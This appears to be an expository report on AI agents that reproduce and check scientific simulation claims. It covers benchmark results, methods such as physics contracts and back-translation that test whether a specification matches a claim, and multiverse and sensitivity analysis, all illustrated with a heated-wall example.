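AutoMat's models date from early 2026, and nobody seems to have published a rerun with later ones. A rerun can change results substantially. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the best score on *MLE-bench*, a set of machine-learning competitions, rose from 17 per cent in October 2024 to 64 per cent in February 2026.

CompMat-Bench offers some evidence on newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Agents based on nine models passed between 62.8 and 97.9 per cent of the single tasks when given a description of the method. These tasks are easier than AutoMat's, because each covers one step and the researchers had already run the computationally demanding simulations.

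The longer workflows, in which the agent runs every calculation itself within five hours, are a closer match. Gemini 4 Argon passed all 24 attempts when the instructions described the method and 21 when they left much of it out. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 22 and 18. Qwen3.8-Max passed only a third of its attempts with the shorter instructions. Working out the method is still harder than carrying it out, but the best models now work it out far more often than AutoMat's results suggest. Most failures in the workflows were scientific errors, such as a wrong physical assumption, rather than software problems.

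### Whether papers state enough to copy

A judge can copy a setup only if the claimant has described it. When the judge has to fill in a missing setting, as it does when live requests leave gaps, that part of the reproduction becomes an independent test, even if the goal was to copy the setup.

*Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows* (Sharma, 2026) examined 57 papers that report quantum calculations on sheets of atoms arranged in pentagons. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, searched each paper for the settings someone would need to restart the calculation, such as the software, the functional and the criteria for stopping. The program counted a setting as present only if the model quoted the text that mentioned it. By this measure, 19 of the 57 papers stated all the settings.

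However, an expert who checked 25 papers found that the model had detected only 67.3 per cent of the settings they contained. Most of the settings it marked as absent were in fact there. Sharma also left out supplementary files, where journals often put technical details, which may explain why 10 of 17 preprints were complete but only 9 of 40 journal articles. For both reasons, the rates of missing settings are upper limits. The total of 19 complete papers may be more accurate. The model and the expert disagreed about whether a paper was complete for five of the 25 papers, but the errors went in both directions and changed the count by only one.

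Even a complete list of settings often leaves out the positions of the atoms. Sharma's system had to rebuild each structure from a standard pattern and let the simulation adjust it. The system then recalculated the size of the repeating unit with different software and a different mathematical description of the electrons. Its results were within 2 per cent of six of the eight published lengths, but differed by about 7 per cent from those for a compound of carbon and silicon. In two other cases, the atoms settled into a different arrangement, so the system withheld the comparisons because they would have been about another structure.

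Haonan Huang's study reports better results. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reproduce 111 papers with quantum calculations, and 75.8 per cent of 571 numerical claims came within 5 per cent of the published value. The same model, also running in Claude Code, led AutoMat with 53 per cent. The different papers help explain the gap. So does the design of Huang's study, which let the agents choose which claims they could attempt in the time available and counted a close number as a match without requiring an identical method.

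Reading the settings correctly is a separate difficulty. *SimAgents* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 41 published simulations of how matter in the universe forms galaxies and larger structures. One GPT-4 agent read the paper, another read the software manual, and they revised the input file together. The agents found 99.55 per cent of the required parameters, and 97.8 per cent of the parameters they wrote were correct. Their F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 98.67, compared with 93.64 for a single agent that read both documents.

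Despite that high score, each simulation still had 0.46 wrong values on average. In one example, a paper gave the width of the simulated region as 100 Mpc/h, but the program expected kpc/h, a unit a thousand times smaller, so the correct entry was 100,000. If 100 is entered instead, the simulation still runs, but the region is a thousand times too narrow and the resulting pattern of matter is completely different. With Qwen3-4B in place of GPT-4, the average rose to 3.05 wrong values per simulation and F1 fell to 81.23, so a stronger model might also have missed fewer settings in Sharma's audit.

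In the SimAgents test, some differences from the reference files weren't errors, since two files can differ in settings that the paper doesn't mention and still give the same output. When people checked the files and allowed for such differences, the single agent's score rose from 91.27 to 93.64.

### Choosing between a copy and an independent test

The case for copying is strongest when the procedure is part of what the claim means. "The model's accuracy is 0.89" refers to particular test data and a particular definition of a correct answer, and a judge that changes either is testing a different claim. Similarly, "ice melts at 146 K in the TIP3P model" is wrong for real water, but a judge that switched to a better water model would be refuting a claim that the claimant didn't make.

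Copying the claimant's setup also helps the judge interpret a disagreement. If the copy gives the published result and the judge's own setup doesn't, the difference must come from something the judge changed. Without the copy, it could come from an error by the claimant or the judge, or from a difference between their programs that isn't an error. For this reason, Sharma's system never returns "refuted".

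But a copy can't reveal a fault it shares with the original, however often the judge runs it. An exact copy of the welding workshop model would have kept its misplaced crane, which the researchers found only because agents had written their own models. A copy also keeps any choices that favour the claim, deliberate or not. For a claim about a real wall or transistor, the claimant's simulation is only a piece of evidence, and the judge has no reason to accept its assumptions.

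The judge should therefore decide first whether the claim is about a procedure or about the world. Copying the claimant's setup is enough to test a claim about a procedure. If the claim is about the world, it's best to start with a copy where the description allows one, then replace the assumptions that look wrong. Running the copy can also show which assumptions to doubt. Haonan Huang's agents weren't asked to criticise the 111 papers, but they raised 88 substantive concerns, 85 of them only after running a calculation. One person classified the concerns, and peer reviewers had probably already removed many of the faults that can be found by careful reading.

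One of those concerns shows how a judge can investigate when a copied setup gives a different result. A paper on tungsten disulfide reported a gap of 571 millielectronvolts (meV) between two electron energies, but the agent calculated 429 meV. Either calculation could have been wrong. The agent had also calculated the gap for molybdenum disulfide, a closely related material, and its result was within 2 per cent of the paper's, which made a general fault in its method less likely. The measured gap for tungsten disulfide, which the agent hadn't seen, is 400 to 410 meV.

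## Checking a specification against the claim

A disagreement between two simulations can reveal a mistake in one of them, but a judge often has only one simulation. It then has to check the specification against the claim, using a reference that lists what the simulation should contain. The source of the reference matters, because matching a wrong reference doesn't show that the specification is right.

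### Rebuilding the equations from the input file

Song and colleagues use their physics contract as the reference for MOOSE input files. A MOOSE file builds its equations from named blocks called kernels, each adding one term. For example, the HeatConduction kernel adds the term for heat flow through a solid, and HeatConductionTimeDerivative adds the term for the change in stored heat. Because kernels and boundary conditions have standard names, a program can identify a file's equations without running the file or using a language model.

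The full method has five steps.

1. A language model reads the request and writes a contract. This lists the equation terms, the boundary and initial conditions, the coefficients, and whether the problem is steady.
2. The model writes an input file, using the contract as a checklist.
3. A program reads the file, looks up each kernel in a table of equation terms, and records the boundary conditions, initial conditions and materials. This gives a second contract, rebuilt from the file.
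4. The program compares the two contracts item by item. Different names don't matter. A variable called "T" in one contract matches "temp" in the other if both appear in the same kinds of terms.
5. The program calculates the Intent Fidelity Score. If the score is below 0.85, the model receives a list of the mismatches and corrects the file, at most twice. The system keeps a correction only if it raises the score.

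The table in step 3 covers 762 of the 766 terms in the benchmark's reference files. If a kernel isn't in the table, the program lists it separately and leaves it out of the score.

One request described two substances, u and v, that spread along a line, where v produces u as it decays. The model's first file left out the production of u and used the wrong type of boundary condition at one end. The file ran, but v had no effect on u. A judge using it would have wrongly refuted the claim that v produces u. The file scored 0.62, and one round of corrections raised the score to 0.98.

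### Scoring the wall by hand

The score is the weighted share of the contract that the file matches:

IFS = 1 − (Σ wⱼfⱼ)/(Σ wⱼ).

Here j runs over the items in the contract, wⱼ is the weight of item j, and fⱼ is 1 if the file doesn't match the item and 0 if it does. Song and colleagues give a weight of 4 to a missing or wrong term for change over time, 3 to a wrong main term, and 2 to a missing link between variables or a wrong type of boundary or initial condition. A wrong value has a weight of 1, and a missing source 0.7.

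The table shows these weights applied to a simple, correct contract for the heated wall and to two faulty files. One fixes the outer face at 20 °C, and the other has the earlier unit error, a conductivity of 0.03.

| Item in the contract | Weight | Outer face fixed at 20 °C | Conductivity of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| steady state | 4 | match | match |
| heat conduction | 3 | match | match |
| inner face has a fixed temperature | 2 | match | match |
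| that temperature is 100 °C | 1 | match | match |
| outer face loses heat to air | 2 | mismatch | match |
| h = 2 W/m²K, air at 20 °C | 1 | mismatch | match |
| conductivity is 3 W/m·K | 1 | match | mismatch |

The weights add up to 14. The first file fails on items worth 3, so it scores 1 − 3/14 = 0.79, and the model has to correct it. The margin is small. If the program compared only the number 20, which appears in both the contract and the file, the file would score 1 − 2/14 = 0.86 and the mistake would pass. Song and colleagues saw a language model make this substitution in a problem with the same h, which caused an error of about 80 degrees near the boundary.

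The second file scores 1 − 1/14 = 0.93 and passes, but in its simulation the outer face settles at 30 °C instead of 95 °C, which reverses the verdict.

The weights reflect how much an error usually changes the equations, but a claim can depend on an item with a low weight. Suppose the wall contains a heat source of 9,600 watts per cubic metre, which raises its outer face to 110 °C, and the claim is that this face is hotter than 100 °C. A simulation run from a file that omits the source gives 95 °C, so the claim appears false. The source has a weight of 0.7 and brings the contract's total weight to 14.7, so the faulty file still scores 1 − 0.7/14.7 = 0.95. A judge should treat any mismatch in an item that affects the observable as a failure, whatever the overall score.

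### The 220-case benchmark

Song and colleagues tested the method on 220 requests, almost half of them about heat conduction. The rest covered the deformation of solids, flow through porous rock, and structural changes within materials. Experts wrote a reference file for each request, and the program from step 3 turned each file into a reference contract. The team used these contracts only for the final scoring and never gave them to the language models.

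The main comparison is between files repaired using error messages and files put through the full method. The same program fixed routine problems, such as missing settings, in both groups. Percentages in the table are of all 220 cases, and a file counts as wrong if it scored below 0.85 against the expert's contract.

| Model | Runs but wrong: error messages | Runs but wrong: equation feedback | Runs and right: error messages | Runs and right: equation feedback |
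|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 31.4% | 43.2% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 30.0% | 42.3% | 56.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 39.1% | 27.7% | 35.0% | 60.0% |

Feedback on the equations also increased the number of files that ran, and the share of those that were wrong fell from about half to about a third. A judge that trusted every completed run would still often test a different claim from the original.

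Some of the gain comes from the contract alone. In a separate comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6's average score rose from 0.744 to 0.800 when it wrote a contract first, and feedback added another 0.016. Feedback helped DeepSeek V4 Flash more. Its score rose from 0.599 to 0.668 with a contract, then to 0.782 when feedback was added.

The full method scored higher than repair from error messages on equation terms but lower on coefficients. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the score for equation terms rose from 0.742 to 0.924, while the score for coefficients fell from 0.745 to 0.633. The other two models in the table showed the same pattern. Some of the fall may come from the scoring, because in one published example the program marked a correct diffusivity as a mismatch after reading it as text instead of a number. Still, a judge can't assume that a file with better equations also has better coefficients.

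### What the score leaves out

Song and colleagues say that the score doesn't cover mesh quality, solver convergence or agreement with measurements, and that it can miss values inside complicated material definitions. Of 766 imperfect files that models wrote without help, 12.5 per cent had errors only in coefficients or materials, and these scored 0.94 on average.

Song and colleagues ran 30 pairs of correct and deliberately altered files to compare the score with actual results. All the simulations converged. Errors in the equations lowered the score, but some files with wrong coefficients still scored near 1 even though their solutions changed noticeably. A second measure, the Material Consistency Score, gives the share of the reference's coefficients and material properties that the file matches. Of the 176 files for which the program could calculate both scores, 32 scored well on equations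 but badly on materials.

The score also doesn't cover the size of the object, because the contract's entry for the domain isn't on the list of scored items. If the judge enters the wall's thickness of 10 centimetres as 10 metres, the outer face settles at 30 °C and the score doesn't change. The treatment of extra terms is also unclear. The published formula adds up only the items in the contract, but the proof that a score of 1 means matching equations assumes that unwanted extra terms count as mismatches.

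The method also needs a simulator whose input names the terms of the equations. Song and colleagues ran small trials with four other equation-solving tools, but they say OpenFOAM, a common program for fluid flow, needs a different approach. The method would reveal little about a molecular simulation, where the important choices are the force field and settings. The reviewing model that compared LAMMPS scripts with the manual checked such settings directly.

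### When the contract contains the same mistake

The benchmark can score input files against an expert's contract, but a judge in ordinary use has only the contract from step 1, which a language model wrote from the same sentence it used to write the input file. A match therefore shows only that the file follows the model's own interpretation of that sentence. If the model takes "loses heat to air at 20 °C" to mean that the outer face is at 20 °C, it writes this into the contract and then into the file. Every item matches, the score is 1, and the judge wrongly reports "refuted".

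Song and colleagues found that better contracts led to better files, as this argument would predict. The published figures don't show how many of the remaining wrong files came from a faulty contract and how many from a failure to follow a good one. The benchmark also makes contracts unusually easy to write, because its requests give all the boundary conditions, initial conditions and material values. If a scientific claim doesn't mention h, the model can put h = 10 in both the contract and the file and get a perfect score, even if the claim was about a wall in strong wind, where h would be much higher.

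Using a different model to write the contract doesn't solve the problem if the model that writes the file can read the contract, because a misreading in the contract could still pass into the file. Song and colleagues tried this arrangement, with DeepSeek V4 Flash writing files from GPT-5.4's contracts. The files scored 0.772 on average, compared with 0.765 when DeepSeek did both steps and 0.792 when GPT-5.4 did both.

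Hiding the contract from the model that writes the file would be better. A wrong file could then get a perfect score only if both models made the same mistake. If each misread one claim in ten, and their mistakes were independent, both would misread about one in a hundred. The real figure is probably higher, because models trained on similar text are likely to misread the same sentences.

### Checks that need no contract

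Yang's Judge Agent relies mainly on general rules of mathematics and physics, so it doesn't need a separate contract. Before a simulation runs, five tests cover the units, the boundary and initial conditions, whether the problem has a stable solution, what kind of problem it is, and how much computing it requires. If a test fails, the system can redesign the simulation up to three times or reject the request. After the run, an audit checks for impossible values and broken conservation laws or symmetries.

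Yang counted silent failures, meaning wrong answers with no warning, in 134 cases. Without the Judge Agent, there were 56 (42 per cent). The tests before the run reduced this to eight, and the audit afterwards reduced it to two (1.5 per cent). Both remaining failures occurred near a point where a small change in conditions makes the system behave differently, such as the load at which a column buckles.

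The 134 cases include 12 that Yang used to design the tests and 50 that were meant to cause trouble. The other 72 are more informative. Twelve outside scientists each supplied six problems they had already solved, and an independent coordinator collected them before the system ran any. The system solved 64 of the 72 (89 per cent), compared with 53 per cent without the Judge Agent. It also rejected two requests as ambiguous, which would often be the right response from a judge.

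Because the scientists compared the answers with their own solutions, a misread problem would normally have counted as a failure. This makes the 89 per cent better evidence about specifications than Yang's error bounds, which apply only if the specification is correct. However, Yang's conflict of interest matters for these results, and Yang is the preprint's only author. The Judge Agent also gave the system extra attempts at a problem, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from them.

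Yang tested directly for specification errors, using 20 vague or incomplete requests. The language model wrote incorrect equations for four of them, and the Judge Agent detected all four. Elsewhere in the preprint, Yang reports a detection rate of 75 per cent, perhaps because the system corrected three of the four by itself and needed a person's help with the other. Four errors are too few to estimate a detection rate reliably.

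Such checks work when a misreading breaks a physical rule. In a medical imaging example, the system without the Judge Agent assumed the scanner had turned through 360 degrees instead of 180, and the resulting image contained 5,326 negative values for a quantity that can't be negative. The wall with its outer face fixed at 20 °C breaks no such rule, so these checks would miss the error. The behavioural checks on factory models had the same weakness.

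### A reference written by people

*Towards Verifiable and Self-Correcting AI Physicists for Quantum Many-Body Simulations* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes PhysVEC, a system that reproduces published calculations of how large numbers of quantum particles behave together. People supply the reference. One agent writes the program in separate blocks, such as one for the particles' positions and another for their energy. A second agent tests each block alone and then in combination with the others. A third makes three scientific checks.

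| Check | What the agent does | Example with the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | compares the program with a list of the correct physics and settings | the list includes k = 3 and heat loss with h = 2 |
| Physical assertions | changes the conditions to a case with a known answer | as h approaches 0, the outer face approaches 100 °C |
| Convergence | increases the numerical effort until the result stops changing | a finer mesh gives the same temperature |

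The assertion about h would catch the wall with its outer face fixed at 20 °C, because that file has no h to change. It wouldn't catch the conductivity of 0.03, because the outer face of that wall also approaches 100 °C as h approaches 0. The rubric would catch both mistakes, but the convergence check wouldn't catch either of them.

Deng and colleagues assembled 100 tasks from 21 published articles and tested four language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. When an agent only ran its program and repaired the errors, generally fewer than half of the programs ran. Access to software manuals raised that share, but rarely above 75 per cent. When PhysVEC tested the blocks separately, all the programs ran in most combinations of model and subject.

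In one task without PhysVEC, Claude Sonnet 4 had to simulate electrons on two linked chains, but its program used the wrong number of electrons. The program ran without an error but gave a result far from the published one.

Because the scientific checks require a lot of computation, Deng and colleagues ran them on only five tasks. With every model, PhysVEC completed more of these tasks correctly than the simpler methods did. However, the simpler methods lacked both the programming tests and the scientific checks, so the comparison doesn't show how much the scientific checks contributed. Five tasks also give little indication of how often the checks would miss an error.

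In one published case, the task was to calculate how particles spread out in a bowl-shaped trap. Checking the program against the rubric showed that it used the wrong trap depth and did not rescale the result. After corrections, the program passed all six physical assertions, and the agent raised the number of calculation cycles from 40 to 80 to make sure the result had stopped changing. The final graph was almost identical to the published one.

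People wrote the rubric and the assertions for each task, so these checks can't repeat a language model's misreading, as a contract that the model writes itself can. But this requires an expert to work out much of the correct specification beforehand. Deng and colleagues name this dependence on experts as a limitation and want future systems to write the checks automatically. Such a system could again share a misreading with the model that writes the program, unless the two worked separately.

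### Matching each phrase with a part of the specification

An audit can also check a specification against the claim's own words, and researchers who translate mathematics into formal languages have developed ways to do this. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduces FaithAlign, a benchmark in which a language model has to link each phrase of a mathematical text to the matching part of a Lean statement and label each link faithful or unfaithful. In a companion test with some of the context removed, the model can also label a link undecidable, meaning that the text allows different readings and the label depends on which one is right.

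A link can also have nothing at one end, to record a condition that the translation dropped or added. The table shows the method applied to the wall with the outer face fixed at 20 °C.

| Claim or data | Specification | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "the outer face" | temperature at x = L | faithful |
| "above 60 °C" | threshold of 60 °C in the decision rule | faithful |
| "stays" | temperature in the steady state | undecidable without context |
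| "loses heat to air at 20 °C" | outer face fixed at 20 °C | unfaithful |
| h = 2 W/m²K | nothing | unfaithful |
| nothing | same conductivity throughout the wall | faithful, since readers would assume it |

A single unfaithful link makes the whole specification unfaithful. If no link is unfaithful but at least one is undecidable, the result is undecidable. The audit also covers the observable and the decision rule, which the MOOSE contract omits, and shows the judge exactly what to correct.

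Context matters because a phrase can depend on a definition many pages earlier. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, a textbook uses the symbol F for either the real or the complex numbers. A Lean translation of a theorem allowed only the complex numbers, so it left out the theorem's claim about real numbers. The mistake appeared in a benchmark prepared by experts, and other experts corrected it later. A careful reading by one person therefore doesn't guarantee that a specification matches the claim.

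The benchmark has 460 pairs of texts and translations, in which four experts marked 4,982 links. The translation is unfaithful in 296 of the pairs. GPT-6 Astra was the best of eight models at finding defects, with an F1 score of 47.8 per cent. F1 combines the share of reported defects that were real with the share of real defects that the model reported. The score also drops when a model highlights too much or too little text, so it somewhat understates how well the model notices that something is wrong.

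The model found every defect in 34.3 per cent of the unfaithful translations, but in only 4.5 per cent of those with two or more defects. These figures imply a rate of about 71 per cent for translations with a single defect, so a judge should repeat the audit after each correction. The model also failed to link 68.6 per cent of the defects that involved the surrounding context.

Feng and colleagues then removed the informal context from a separate set of 146 pairs, which made 85 of them undecidable. GPT-6 Astra labelled only 28.2 per cent of these as undecidable and often gave a definite answer for the rest. An AI judge might likewise label "stays" as faithful even though the wall could start cold. These rates may not carry over to scientific claims, which differ from mathematical statements, but they give little reason to trust a single audit by a language model.

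### Translating the specification back into words

Another way to check a specification is to describe it in ordinary language and compare the description with the claim. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) uses this method in Monty, a system that translates sentences about Java programs into conditions a computer can test.

A language model writes several formal versions of a sentence and then describes each one in words. It compares each description with the original sentence, clause by clause, to find anything omitted or added. The system scores each version on this comparison more than once, averages the scores, and discards versions that average below 0.6 out of 1.

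According to one sentence, a newly inserted element will appear at a given position in a list if that position is valid. One version wrongly excluded the position at the end of the list. This error was visible in its description, and the version scored 0.525. Another version failed whenever the inserted element was null, Java's marker for "no object". Its description left out this error and included only that the element at the position "equals the inserted element", so the version got a perfect score.

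An exact description of the wall would read "the inner face is held at 100 °C and the outer face at 20 °C". Comparing this with the claim's "loses heat to air at 20 °C" reveals the error, which a looser description such as "air at 20 °C cools the outer face" would hide. The model that writes the description should therefore not see the claim, because it might repeat the claim's wording. For a MOOSE file, the program that rebuilds the equations could supply the facts, and the model would only put them into words.

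The comparison can still miss an error in units. If the judge enters the unconverted conductivity of 0.03 in a file without units, the description contains the same number as the data. The error would be much easier to find if the description stated the units the solver uses.

### Finding a case on which two readings disagree

When two formulas both seem to match the sentence, Monty looks for a situation in which one holds and the other fails. The user then decides which result fits the sentence's intended meaning, without having to read either formula. In the list example, the situation was inserting a null element.

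A judge can do the same with the readings of "stays above 60 °C". It can describe a wall that starts at 20 °C and passes 60 °C after 43 minutes, and ask the claimant whether that counts as staying above 60 °C. A claimant can answer this more easily than a question about time operators.

The judge can expose the mistaken boundary condition with a similar question, by asking whether the outer face could be at 95 °C while the air is at 20 °C. The claimant will say yes if the face loses heat gradually, but a specification that fixes the face at the air's temperature rules this out. The judge only needs to ask about differences that could affect the verdict, so it can put off asking about heat loss by radiation.

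Monty also allows for the user's sentence being false. It runs automatic tests on the Java program and keeps the best-matching version that passes and the best-matching version that fails. A judge must also be neutral, because choosing whichever reading makes a claim true would hide false claims.

On 541 sentences about 22 Java classes, Monty improved its precision, the proportion of returned translations that were correct. With a fairly small language model, precision rose from 75 to 91.6 per cent on one set of sentences and from 64 to 85 per cent on another. These gains came from the whole system, including the tests on the program. Liu and colleagues also simulated the user with a program that knew the correct translation, which made it more reliable than a real claimant.

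The method can only choose between the versions it has. If every version fixes the wall's outer face at 20 °C, they agree in every case, so there is no difference to ask the judge about. Having several models write specifications separately makes it more likely that at least one is right.

The next table applies the audits to six mistakes with the wall. "Maybe" means the audit could expose the mistake, but only if a language model notices it. "If versions differ" means the audit can expose the mistake only if at least one other version is free of it. The PhysVEC column assumes a correct human-written rubric that lists the wall's data and observable.

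| Mistake | MOOSE score | Judge Agent | PhysVEC | Phrase matching | Back-translation | Distinguishing cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The file fixes the outer face at 20 °C, but the contract is right | yes, narrowly | no | yes | maybe | maybe | if versions differ |
| The contract and the file both fix the outer face at 20 °C | no | no | yes | maybe | maybe | if versions differ |
| The conductivity is 0.03 because of a unit error | mismatch listed, but the file passes | no | yes | maybe | unlikely | if versions differ |
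| The observable is the wall's average temperature | no | no | yes | maybe | maybe | if versions differ |
| "Stays" has two readings and the judge considers only one | no | no | only if the rubric's author notices | maybe | unlikely | if versions differ |
| The outer face also radiates heat, but neither the claim nor any version mentions it | no | no | only if the rubric's author thinks of it | no | no | no |

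## Varying the specification to see whether the verdict holds

All the audits in the previous section compare a specification with the claim. A vague claim can match several specifications, and defending one of them leaves the verdicts from the others unknown. The judge can instead run many admissible specifications and report where the verdict changes.

### Where the wall's verdict changes

Suppose the claim is that the wall's outer face stays above 60 °C when "cooled by air", and the data include every value except the heat transfer coefficient h. By the earlier formula, the face is at exactly 60 °C when h = k/L = 30 W/m²K, so the claim holds only if h is below that value. The face settles at 89 °C with h = 5 and at 50 °C with h = 50.

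ASHRAE's *Heat Transfer*, a handbook chapter from the American society of heating and air-conditioning engineers, gives typical coefficients for gases such as air. The last two columns show the results of applying the wall formula to these coefficients.

| Air | h (W/m²K) | Outer face | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| still, moved only by the warmth of the surface | 2 to 25 | 95 to 64 °C | supported throughout |
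| driven by wind or a fan | 25 to 250 | 64 to 29 °C | depends on the speed |

Air flowing at 30 metres per second over a plate one metre long gives a heat transfer coefficient, h, of about 80. In turbulent flow, h is roughly proportional to the speed to the power 0.8, so it reaches 30 at about 9 metres per second, a fresh breeze. The estimate is rough, but a claimant is more likely to know the wind speed than h. Until someone supplies the wind speed, the verdict on "cooled by air" is "undetermined".

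A second open choice, whether h includes radiation, can also move the flip point. If h covers only the heat carried off by the air, radiation adds a separate coefficient of about 6 W/m²K for a painted face at 60 °C, so the verdict flips at h = 24 instead of 30.

### Eighteen teams with one problem description

In *Benchmarking CO2 Storage Simulations*, Nordbotten, Fernø and colleagues (2025) describe SPE11, a comparison in which many teams simulated the same underground stores of carbon dioxide. The organisers tried to specify the problem completely, including the equations, rock properties, wells and injection rates. Four likely participants tested a draft of the description, and the teams compared early results at two workshops. Of the 45 groups that signed up, 18 submitted valid results.

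The main analysis covers a vertical slice of rock 8.4 km wide, for which the teams submitted 34 results. For each pair of results, Nordbotten and colleagues calculated 15 differences in quantities such as pressure and the mass of carbon dioxide in each place. They divided each difference by its median over all pairs, then averaged the ratios to get the distance between the two results, while limiting the influence of very large ratios. Two results that differ by the median amount on all 15 measures are therefore at a distance of 1.

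| Results compared | Distance |
|---|---|
| all 34 | 1.31 on average |
| 16 with the same grid and standard methods | 0.89 on average |
| same team, grid up to twice as fine in each direction | 0.50 on average |
| same team, two simulators | 0.62 and 0.91 |
| different teams, same simulator | 0.62 to 1.20 |

Nordbotten and colleagues then argue that grids and numerical methods did not cause most of the variation, because the 16 results that shared them were still 0.89 apart, much more than the change from a moderately finer grid. Changing the simulator within a team made about as much difference as changing the team and keeping the simulator. That leaves what people did without reporting it, such as simplifying the description, misreading it or making mistakes. They conclude that these unreported choices had at least as much influence as the reported computational ones.

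The elimination is incomplete, because some of the 16 results also had other reported differences, including in their fluid models. The simulator comparisons involve only a few pairs. When one team refined its grid much further, its result moved by 0.91, so the standard grid was too coarse to give a settled answer. There is good evidence that the people matter about as much as moderate changes of grid or program, but it doesn't measure their influence separately.

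The organisers did trace some differences to particular mistakes. One team set a constant pressure at the top boundary, so too much carbon dioxide entered the sealing rock. In a three-dimensional version of the problem, another team placed a well 100 metres too high in all four of its results. After the deadline, teams and organisers corrected about 80 per cent of the retained data by volume, although many corrections concerned units and reporting.

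How much these differences matter to a judge depends on the claim. In the three-dimensional version, every team found that at most 1 per cent of the injected carbon dioxide entered the sealing rock, so all their results would support a claim that less than 2 per cent does. But only five of the 22 results showed any free carbon dioxide reaching a second storage area, and four of those five came from the team with the misplaced well.

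### Multiverse analysis and many analysts

Statisticians have developed methods for a similar problem, since one dataset can be analyzed in many reasonable ways. In 2016, Sara Steegen and co-workers proposed multiverse analysis, in which a researcher lists the defensible options for each choice, runs every combination and shows all the results. In 2020, Uri Simonsohn and co-workers published a related method, the specification curve, in which the researcher sorts the results by size, marks the choices behind each one, and tests whether the whole set could plausibly have arisen without a real effect.

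A small multiverse for the wall combines three values of h with two treatments of radiation.

| | h = 2 | h = 10 | h = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h includes radiation | 95 °C | 80 °C | 54 °C |
| radiation is extra | 82 °C | 71 °C | 52 °C |

Four of the six specifications support "above 60 °C". Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, use a similar share, the survival rate, for published statistical findings. They measure the influence of a choice by how far the survival rate changes between its options. In the table, changing h moves the rate from 100 per cent to zero, while the rate is 67 per cent with or without extra radiation. However, radiation does change the verdict at h = 27, where the face is at 62 °C without extra radiation and 58 °C with it. This effect doesn't appear in the table because none of its values of h is near the point where the verdict flips.

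Many-analyst studies find the options by giving independent teams the same data and question. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes the best-known example, in which 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine didn't. In another study, 73 teams tested a hypothesis about immigration and social policy. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) notes that the choices identified by that study's organisers explained only 2.6 per cent of the variation between results and left 95.2 per cent unexplained. Like the SPE11 organisers, the study's organisers couldn't explain most of the disagreement from what the teams had reported.

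Language models make such studies easy to run. Bertran and colleagues ran AI analysts 4,946 times on three datasets, including the one on referees. A separate model checked each run and accepted 67 per cent. Accepted runs still reached opposite conclusions, even though the instructions specified which quantity to estimate.

Gao and Xiao gave 150 agents ten years of stock-market data and asked, among other questions, how trading volume had changed, without specifying how to measure it. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found a rise of 6.1 per cent a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6 per cent. Both answers can be correct because "volume" can mean either measure. A judge that averaged them would report a small rise that neither group found.

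### Sensitivity auditing

Sensitivity analysis measures how much each input contributes to the uncertainty in a result. Many modellers change one input at a time, which takes few runs but misses the effects of changing inputs together. Starting from h = 5 with no extra radiation, raising h to 27 gives a face temperature of 62 °C, and adding radiation instead gives 77 °C. Neither change alone alters the verdict, but both together give 58 °C, which does.

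The problem grows with the number of inputs. If ten inputs each range from −1 to 1, runs that change one of them at a time stay inside a sphere of radius 1, which fills only 0.25 per cent of the ten-dimensional cube of possible settings. Andrea Saltelli and Paola Annoni used this geometry in 2010 to argue for changing the inputs together.

In 2013, Saltelli and co-workers proposed sensitivity auditing, a set of seven rules for models that inform public decisions. An auditor checks for unstated assumptions, for uncertainty that someone has understated or exaggerated to suit a purpose, and for mathematics used mainly to lend authority. Another rule, "do the right sums", means checking that the model addresses the question people need answered. If residents want to know whether a child could burn a hand on the wall, the judge should study the hottest spot instead of the average. The judge won't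 discover this by varying h, but an auditor who talks to the residents might notice it. The rules don't produce a score, and two auditors can reach different conclusions.

### Robustness audits for simulated societies

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, make a similar demand of simulations in which language models play people. In one test, GPT-5.2 played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The instructions described the same strategic character in prose, a list or a table. Changing only the format shifted the cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points. The same change shifted another model's rate by one point, so a simulation that is stable with one model may be unstable with another.

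Ye and colleagues argue that stronger claims need stronger audits. For a simulation that only suggests hypotheses, they want evidence that the result doesn't depend on a single prompt, random seed or model. For a causal claim, they also want tests that vary the agents, their memory, their interactions and the measurements. They set the highest standard for policy advice, because readers may mistake a simulated effect for a prediction.

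They also distinguish changes to a simulation's design from changes to its wording alone. A judge can test itself by changing only the wording. For example, "the wall is cooled by air" and "air cools the wall" mean the same thing. If the judge picks a heat transfer coefficient of h = 5 for one and h = 40 for the other, the wording has determined the verdict, and the judge should report the instability.

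### Who decides what is admissible

Whoever chooses the specifications also determines the range of results. A claim about an indoor wall looks unsettled if the list includes h = 40, and a claim about a windy coast looks safe if the list omits it. Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad have objected that most multiverse analyses include alternatives without justification, and they warn that an uncurated multiverse can become an analytic "black hole".

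One reply is to screen the options. Simonsohn and co-workers require each specification to be justified by theory, statistically valid and different from the others. Gao and Xiao built a system that applies these conditions to published papers. One agent lists the options and another grades them before any agent has seen a result. For ten papers, the first agent listed 1,857 options, and the second graded 952 as valid, 624 as questionable and 281 as invalid.

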